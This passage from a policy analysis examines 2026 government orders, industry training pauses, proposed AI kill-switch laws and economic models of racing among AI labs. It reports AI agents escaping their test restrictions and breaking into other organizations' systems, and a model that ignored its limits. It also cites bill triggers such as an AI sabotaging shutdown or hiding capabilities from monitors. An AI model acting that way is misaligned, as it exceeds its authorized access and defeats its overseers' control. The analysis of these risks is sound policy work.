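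OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but said in its launch announcement that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users. It said it had agreed because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The broad release came thirteen days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

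Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said the country now had an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell what would keep it out of trouble, so its safest course is to ask officials before releasing anything, as OpenAI seems to have done. The June order against Anthropic probably made officials' request harder for OpenAI to refuse, since it had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model first and argued with officials afterwards. But OpenAI linked its limited release to the executive order, which came ten days before the action against Anthropic.

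Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale with Anthropic for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. If the government adopted such a scale, developers would have a better idea of what might trigger an order.

### The pauses from July to September

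In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents in its internal tests had escaped their restrictions and broken into another company's systems. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using other software.) *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found a few cases of unauthorized access. Both companies stopped some of their work.

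| Company | When | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early August | Internal work on Astra, its next flagship model, that did not meet stricter security controls |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some of the training that prepares its newest models for release |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks |
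| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments |
| OpenAI | From late September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools |
| OpenAI | Reported on 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Reuters reported the first of these, and OpenAI described the next two in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The late September pause followed further incidents, though the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press differ on which ones prompted it. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits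 set for it in internal tests.

Both companies kept competing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. The pauses therefore covered only particular kinds of work and were not the general slowdown that some people were calling for.

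### Why the companies paused

The incidents best explain when the companies paused training. The threat of a government order was most vivid in the second half of June, while Fable 5 was offline, but neither company announced a pause until after the July discovery. Anthropic also began searching its test records after OpenAI's disclosure, not after the June order.

The choice of what to pause also suggests that the companies were responding to the incidents rather than to the June order. The order took a finished product off the market because of a weakness in its safeguards. A company trying to avoid a repeat would strengthen its safeguards and consult officials before a release, and both companies did this. They would have had less reason to stop internal training and testing, which the order did not cover, but their agents had escaped during that work. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is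 the exception, because an order could block a release, although a model that ignores its limits is a good reason to delay a release in any case.

If companies were pausing mainly because they feared the federal government, they should have become less willing to pause as that threat seemed to recede. Axios reported that by 14 September President Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, yet OpenAI's broadest pause came about eleven days later.

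This is useful evidence against expected legislation as the main cause, because the President's opposition made a federal law less likely. It is weaker evidence against fear of another order, because the administration had already been hostile to AI regulation before the June order. In May 2025 it said it would withdraw AI export rules that it considered burdensome, and in its executive order of 2 June it boasted of cutting bureaucracy, ten days before the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter. When the President said that he is the guardrail, he was saying that he would rather decide case by case, not promising to leave companies alone.

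Companies might still pause to influence a law they do not expect soon. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported, and members of Congress had introduced bills since July. A company that has visibly held back would have more influence over such rules. But this motive would not explain when OpenAI paused or which kinds of work it stopped.

Fear of liability is much harder to separate from concern about the incidents, because both would lead companies to pause the same work at the same time. The agents had entered other organizations' systems, so the companies could expect lawsuits and investigations, and a company that continued the same tests would look reckless in court. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating the AI industry by the end of September.

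Reputation probably explains some of the publicity. Both companies had filed confidentially to go public, and a pause can reassure customers and investors that a company has its systems under control. But a company that cared only about appearances would choose something cheaper than delaying its largest training run.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry should slow its progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The pauses do not appear to be the start of that slowdown. Most had begun before Amodei wrote, and both men said that no company could slow the whole industry alone, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

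Most likely, the June order changed how the companies released models, and the July incidents changed how they trained and tested them. The evidence can't show whether the companies would have paused after the same incidents without the June order. An embarrassing incident makes another order more likely, so a company might pause partly to show officials that they don't need to step in. In that case, fear of government intervention would help determine whether the company paused at all, while the incident would determine when.

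OpenAI paused more than Anthropic did, even though only Anthropic had received an order. But OpenAI also had the more serious incidents, and it had received a request from the same government in June. A better comparison would need a developer with similar incidents and no reason to fear an order, and no American developer fits that description. The companies also chose what to disclose, so outsiders can't tell whether they quietly cancelled other projects after June.

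### How investors treated the risk

Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, eleven days before the order. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. If investors thought the government might keep taking Anthropic's best models off the market, that value should have fallen a lot.

The only market price from the time is for a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where people bet on the value of unlisted companies. It fell 3.7% after the order, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic shutdown order hits pre-IPO share market*. This market is small and speculative, so the figure deserves little weight. It also has the same problem as a bank's bond spread, because it combines the chance of a halt with the damage a halt would do. A 3.7% fall means that traders thought repeated halts about 7 percentage points more likely if those halts would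 destroy half of Anthropic's value, but 37 points more likely if they would destroy a tenth of it.

The order may also have cost Anthropic little in the short run. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the suspended models were expensive to run, and that subscribers would have had them for only two weeks before having to pay extra. The bigger risk was that customers would look for suppliers whose products the US government could not switch off.

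By October, reports suggested that the share sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The June order had not scared investors away, but this does not show that they ignored the risk, since they might have offered even more without it. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the June order among the events that could hurt its business and warns that similar actions could follow, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Even if the government later reversed such an action, the company could suffer "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the concern is mostly about its relationships outside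 government.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Supporters of halt powers hope investors will see recklessness as the main cause of a halt, so it is awkward for them that a company is telling investors its caution might provoke one.

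A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, though. Companies list almost every danger they can think of, partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and includes risks to humanity. The list gives no probability for another order.

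OpenAI filed confidentially, so its list of risks is not yet public. There also seems to be no public evidence of how lenders price the risk of a halt, for example through loans that cost more or fall due early if a government suspends the borrower's models.

Anthropic's spending plans give it a strong reason to avoid any long interruption, whether ordered by the government or chosen by the company. It has promised to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total commitments of this kind at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of money on hand. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. Investors who buy shares on those terms would have good reason to complain if Anthropic alone stopped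 for long.

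## The halt powers proposed or enacted for AI by late 2026

The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export rules that were not written for AI models. Lawmakers have since proposed halt powers designed for AI, but at the end of November 2026 only the European Commission's was in force. The two main bills in Congress would give developers different reasons to be careful. The AI Kill Switch Act would mostly affect products already on sale, after something had gone wrong with them. The FRONTIER Act could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally, but only if the Commerce Secretary found that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

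### The powers side by side

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House the same day.

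In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The European Commission's power comes from the EU's AI Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's report | EU AI Act |
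|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident", such as a loss of control, has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | The Commission finds a restriction "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials | European Commission |
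| Who is covered | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Major developers of advanced models | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU |
| Training and internal use | Mostly not | Both | Shutdown plans would include stopping training | Mostly not |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and a crime if willful | Not set | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
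| Start date | No delay for orders; shutdown rules due 90 days after enactment | No date given for orders; safety frameworks due a year after enactment | Needs legislation | 2 August 2026 |
| Status at the end of November 2026 | In a House committee | In House committees | Recommendation | In force |

### When officials could act

The Kill Switch Act covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. It also covers incidents that involve no harm, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer never intended. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement, which would make the power easier to use than the OLA.

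The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Anadolu Agency described the break-in as a warning, not as an event that would necessarily have triggered the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether the bill would have applied as an open question.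 A government lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a structured test once they had escaped it.

The exclusion makes sense because developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they would do this less if every discovery could lead to a shutdown. But the exclusion also weakens the threat of a shutdown over internal testing, where the July incidents happened.

The revenue test could leave another gap. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If officials applied the test to each model separately, it would exclude a model released in June 2026, because that model earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could close the gap, since the bill tells it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

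Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A report could lead to an order, so a company that monitors poorly might be better off than one that monitors carefully. The Secretary must consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but no similar provision protects a company from an order.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger looks much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

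This wording requires the risk to be imminent but allows the catastrophe itself to be far off. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon presents a risk today, even if nobody is likely to try for years. Read literally, the power is much broader than its name suggests. But officials could not rely on that reading, because the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and a judge might decide that Congress meant something more urgent.

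A temporary order could last 45 days and a final order 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Developers would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. A developer could therefore work out in advance how to avoid a halt, which nobody could do before the June order.

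The FRONTIER Act would also be the only authority under which a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, had criticised the government for improvising a response with powers not designed for frontier AI and without due process for the company. The bill would prevent some of this improvisation, but an official could still issue an order for a different stated reason, such as export control.

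In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to meet its ordinary duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can act without an emergency, so a developer that neglects routine safety work already risks losing access to the EU market. But the Commission can talk to the developer first and accept binding commitments instead, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

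### Training and internal use

The actions listed in the Kill Switch Act are stopping a model from responding, cutting off its users and shutting it down. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, and it covers only companies that offer their systems to outsiders. A developer worried about an order could keep its newest model in-house and use it to speed up its own research. This would make the public safer from misuse of the model but would do little to limit the developer's ability to scale recklessly.

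The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would cover any developer that had started training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including developers with no products or revenue. This would make it much less attractive to keep a dangerous model in-house.

California's report also covers training. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would have to prepare shutdown plans that include stopping training runs, disabling agents and working with cloud providers. Independent experts would test the plans regularly. The plans resemble banks' living wills, though a bank cannot test its own failure in the same way.

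The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. But according to the report, models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. A developer that expected tougher rules could therefore put a model beyond the state's reach by publishing its weights first.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately but would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. CalMatters says the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. A company that acted promptly could probably avoid an order, so the power gives companies a good incentive to prepare for an incident but a weaker one to prevent it.

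### What a fine of $20 million a day would do

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, or about $192 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an order is about a tenth of that. If an order shut down everything OpenAI sells and the fine were the only penalty, the company would lose much less money by ignoring the order than by obeying it.

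The comparison overstates the cost of obeying, because a company that shuts down a model no longer pays to run it. If running costs were 60% of revenue, obeying would cost about $77 million a day, still nearly four times the fine. An order might also cover only one model or capability, which would make obeying cheaper.

Beyond the fine, the Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". That would presumably include an injunction. Defying an injunction is contempt of court, for which judges can impose much larger fines and jail the people responsible. Officials would also verify compliance through audits or inspections, so a company could not easily pretend to have obeyed. A big developer probably would not defy an order openly under these conditions, and Anthropic obeyed the June order at once.

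The Kill Switch Act's fine would be much harsher for smaller companies. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, just enough to be covered, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would be about fifteen times its daily revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $70 billion, the EU's 3% limit would be $2.1 billion, and the Kill Switch Act's daily fine would take 105 days to reach that amount.

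The FRONTIER Act would cap fines at only $10 million per violation per day, but it would make willful violations crimes. Criminal liability is probably the stronger threat, because managers can use shareholders' money to pay a fine but would bear a conviction themselves.

The main incentive for developers to be careful beforehand should be the cost of obeying a halt. A 30-day halt of everything OpenAI sells would cost it $5.8 billion in revenue, even without a fine. Penalties only need to be large enough to make the company comply.

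One clause in the Kill Switch Act weakens the duty to prepare. A breach caused by a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown system failed when officials needed it might therefore escape a fine, so it has less reason to test the system in advance. Regular independent tests, as in California's proposal, would catch such defects earlier.

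### Would companies do only the minimum?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a mandatory kill switch could create a "lowest common denominator" standard. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns that companies would meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing on safety. He also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and fears it would hold back American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on.

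His first objection is fairly convincing when applied to the duty to maintain a shutdown system, because companies can learn to pass a fixed test without becoming much safer. Critics say the same about living wills. The objection applies less well to emergency orders, because these would follow from what a company's systems did, and completing a checklist wouldn't protect it.

The objection also holds only if companies would otherwise do more than the minimum. Some have, as in the pauses of 2026, but a legal minimum would matter most for developers that do less than their rivals. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can actually shut them down (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

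In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards because they did not trust companies to set their own. They also wanted states to remain free to go further. That would ease Thierer's worry, since the federal minimum would not also be the maximum.

Thierer also worries about free speech, because he thinks a government could abuse a kill switch over any communications technology. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because of similar concerns. Some observers saw the June order as political punishment, so the risk is not just theoretical. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and expiry dates protect against such abuse better than the Kill Switch Act does.

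### Acting before an emergency

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the system of independent checks the FRONTIER Act would create, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". By that point, the developer has already decided how fast to scale and how much to spend on safety.

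A developer might still make those decisions more carefully to avoid a halt, but only if it thought one was likely enough. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of creating an imminent catastrophic risk, and that officials would notice and act half the time. If a 90-day halt cost the developer $17 billion of revenue, the expected cost would be about $86 million a year, which is less than half a day's revenue for a company the size of OpenAI.

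Some duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply all the time. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safeguards, and that organization would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to report incidents such as a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

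But a bad assessment would not by itself let the Secretary restrict a model. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticises the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. Bank regulators had more options with living wills, and they temporarily banned Wells Fargo from making acquisitions. A similar AI rule might stop a developer from starting a bigger training run until it had fixed a known fault.

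### Other approaches

Some proposals would have the government check models before release instead of halting them in an emergency. A draft under negotiation in the Senate would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would face checks on every release far more often than an emergency halt, so they would have less reason to doubt that the government would use its power to check models.

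Anthropic supports something similar. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety testing with government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, but he opposes stopping AI development altogether. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligence" permanently, so a developer could not avoid the restriction by being careful.

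Companies have said less about emergency shutdowns. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar told CalMatters that California's report had advanced the conversation on matters such as independent evaluation, but the remarks CalMatters quoted did not mention the shutdown power.

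President Trump prefers a voluntary alternative. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court. An auditor's criticism could still embarrass a company, especially one selling shares to the public, but it would do less to restrain a developer willing to accept the criticism.

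### Prospects for the American proposals

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Rep. Ted Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he will be better placed to promote the bill if he has to reintroduce it. In August he was already arguing that AI models were carrying out unauthorized hacks, which supporters can cite as a reason for urgency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

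Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the House could vote on a combined AI package in December. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.

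Semafor described the Senate draft as the only bill with a real chance of passing before 2027. Democrats will have majorities in Congress from January, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trump could also veto a bill. He has called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

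California may well act first. Its legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, told CalMatters that he would move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". The original FRONTIER Act might not block such a law, because the state rules it would preempt do not clearly include emergency shutdown orders.

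## When a halt power would deter, provoke a race or change little

Whichever of these powers becomes law, developers will weigh the risk of a halt against what they could gain by scaling faster than is safe. A halt power deters recklessness only if developers expect officials to use it, expect them to halt mostly careless firms, and would lose a lot from a halt. It provokes a race if developers expect it to stop new work but spare whatever they finish beforehand. It changes little if they doubt that officials will act, or if the gain from getting ahead is big enough.

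### When recklessness pays

Suppose a developer can take a careful path or a reckless one. The reckless path gives it a better chance of winning a prize, such as leadership of the AI market, but also makes it more likely to meet the trigger for a halt. Recklessness pays if:

**added chance of winning × prize > chance of use × added chance of triggering × loss when halted**

The chance of use is the chance that officials act once a developer has met the trigger, so it measures the power's credibility.

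Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 and recklessness adds 10 percentage points to the developer's chance of winning it. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Suppose recklessness also makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to meet the conditions for a halt, and a halt would leave it 50 worse off. If officials were certain to act, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 50 = 15. The power therefore deters recklessness only if the chance that officials would act when the conditions are met exceeds 10 ÷ 15, or two thirds.

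That is a high bar by banking standards. In Berndt and colleagues' model, even after Dodd-Frank, creditors of the largest US banks saw only about a 13% chance that the government would let them take losses. If developers thought a halt equally unlikely, their expected loss would be about 2, and the gain from recklessness would still easily exceed it. After the June 2026 order, developers may think a halt is more likely than that.

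The loss of 50 applies when rivals keep working while the developer is halted. If officials halted every leading developer at once, each would roughly keep its place in the race. If that cut the loss to 20, the expected loss would be only 6 even if officials were certain to act, which is too little to deter the developer.

The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Change to the example | Gain from recklessness | Expected loss if officials always act | Chance of use needed to deter |
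|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Officials halt rivals too, so the loss falls to 20 | 10 | 6 | Cannot deter |
| The prize doubles to 200 | 20 | 15 | Cannot deter |
| Recklessness adds only 5 points to the chance of winning | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| A halt costs 100 | 10 | 30 | 33% |

Another weakness of a collective halt is that developers gain less from being careful if a competitor's recklessness can stop their business for a while.

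### When it pays to rush

Now suppose the law takes effect next year. A developer can bring a training run forward so that it finishes first, at an extra cost of 4 for hurriedly rented computers and a less careful design. The run brings a benefit of 10 if the developer can go on using the results after enactment. Rushing pays if:

**chance of keeping the benefit × benefit > cost of moving early**

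With these numbers, also illustrative, the chance must exceed 40%. It was close to 100% for the Landesbanken, whose existing debt kept its guarantee.

An AI developer's chances of keeping the benefits of a training run after a halt order depend on what those benefits are. An order could stop a model on the company's own servers but not copies made from published weights, though publishing the weights also gives away much of the profit. The order could not take away what the company's researchers learned from the run.

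The 40% figure assumes that the law would certainly stop the run if the developer waited. If a later run instead had an even chance of going ahead, waiting would be worth 5, and an early run would have to bring in more than 9 on average to cover its cost and beat waiting. The developer would then need to be more than 90% sure of keeping the benefit.

Developers have little reason to hurry if officials seem unlikely to use a halt power, or if the power treats a model the same way whenever it was trained. In the second case, an early run and a late one would have the same chance of surviving, so a developer that spent 4 to hurry would gain nothing. Developers gain from rushing when the law treats new work much more harshly than old work.

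### How strong the pull of the prize could be

Both conditions treat rivals' behaviour as fixed and ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to the developer. Economists published several models in 2026 that include rivals' responses and this harm.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, and puts a fixed 5% into safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. The race runs from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything.

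Racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same share for every lab to maximize their combined value, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The gap is so large because racing changes what a lab takes into account when it considers another month of delay. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly chances of catastrophe added up) by at least 0.25 percentage points, which compensates the labs for getting their money later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It adds 0.5 because it bears only a third of the risk that its own speed creates, and 7.5 because slowing down would reduce its chance of winning the prize.

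Gan does not include a halt power, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how severe one would have to be to slow racing labs to the common pace. A lab would have to lose about 2.7% of its expected value for each month by which it sped up. If that penalty compounded evenly over the 51 months between the two paces, a lab racing at full speed would lose about three quarters of its expected value. A lab that expected to lead the market for years would lose far less than that from a halt of a few months.

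If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Halting one developer therefore reduces the danger less than halting all of them, but it is a better deterrent, because the halted developer would lose ground to its rivals.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose a 50% share. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and works out what would explain it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69, and competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap on average. The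 model also leaves out foreign rivals and the money that labs earn from customers during the race.

### When rivals can stop together

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms react to each other. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm becomes more advanced, and disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops still earns money from the technology it already has.

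If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where a firm left alone in the race would rather stop than increase its lead. From that point on, either firm can stop first and trust the other to follow.

This can break down if firms learn slowly that a rival has stopped. The first to stop loses ground until its rival notices, and if that takes long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. In one of the paper's examples, this can happen only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. The threshold is that high because racing in the example carries about a 63% chance of disaster in every period, which makes a firm willing to stop even if its rival will be slow to notice.

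Trust also matters, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. Faster detection does not always fix this, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation instead of stopping at the same time.

A publicly announced halt could help with both problems among American developers, since each would know that the others had stopped and had been required to, but it would not help with a developer abroad. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to countries, and if it does, a government that expects its foreign rival never to stop has little reason to halt its own firms.

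Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow firms to pause and start again. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, and disaster threatens only while the leading firm is ahead of it. Whether the firms race or keep pace with safety depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

**lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)**

**upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α**

In these formulas, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, a safe pace is stable but all-out racing is not.

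The paper does not model a halt power. But if officials could permanently end both firms' profits when the firms ran too far ahead of safety, the firms would presumably treat that threat like extra hazard. If the hazard in the example stayed constant at 0.9 whenever the leading firm was ahead of safety, adding a 0.2 hazard of a permanent halt would raise the total to 1.1 and make all-out racing unstable.

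This is consistent with the earlier result that collective halts fail to deter, because that result applies to halts that only postpone the prize rather than end it. A developer halted for 90 days alongside its rivals can still win afterwards, unlike one put out of business with them. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders would normally only postpone the prize.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a model only after its developer deploys it, the developer can build a lead in the meantime. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing then lasts only if the delay before rivals see the model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

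### Whether a careful developer can avoid the trigger

The deterrence condition requires careful developers to be less likely to trigger a halt than reckless ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how this could fail even if everyone obeys the rules. Gan considers a regulator that promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling and that development will never fall more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The second promise is meant to keep a rival from catching up.

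The calculation goes like this:

1. Without any safety work, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times.
2. If a lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
3. Full-speed development takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months.
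4. If safety research turned out to be only 57% as productive as the model assumes, the halvings alone would use up all 30 months.

Below 57%, no lab could keep both promises, however careful it was. At 69%, a lab could keep both by spending a year only on safety research and then following its original development schedule. By then its computing power would have quadrupled, so it would need only an eighth of it for capability research. This plan would reduce the value of its services to customers over five years by 13%, and customers would get nothing until month 30.

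Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so officials could set the trigger at a risk level so low that even careful developers could not get below it in time. Being careful would then barely change the chance of a halt, and developers would have little reason not to race. A limit that careful developers could meet would deter racing better, even though it would allow more risk.

The model also suggests that an emergency halt could come too late. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the model's 18 months, and a pause that moves computing power from research to safety work no longer reduces the total risk if it starts after month 16.7. By then the lab's latest system is already dangerous, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. But the model assumes that the lab keeps running that system during the pause. A halt that also switched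 it off would avoid most of that danger.

### Where banks and AI developers differ

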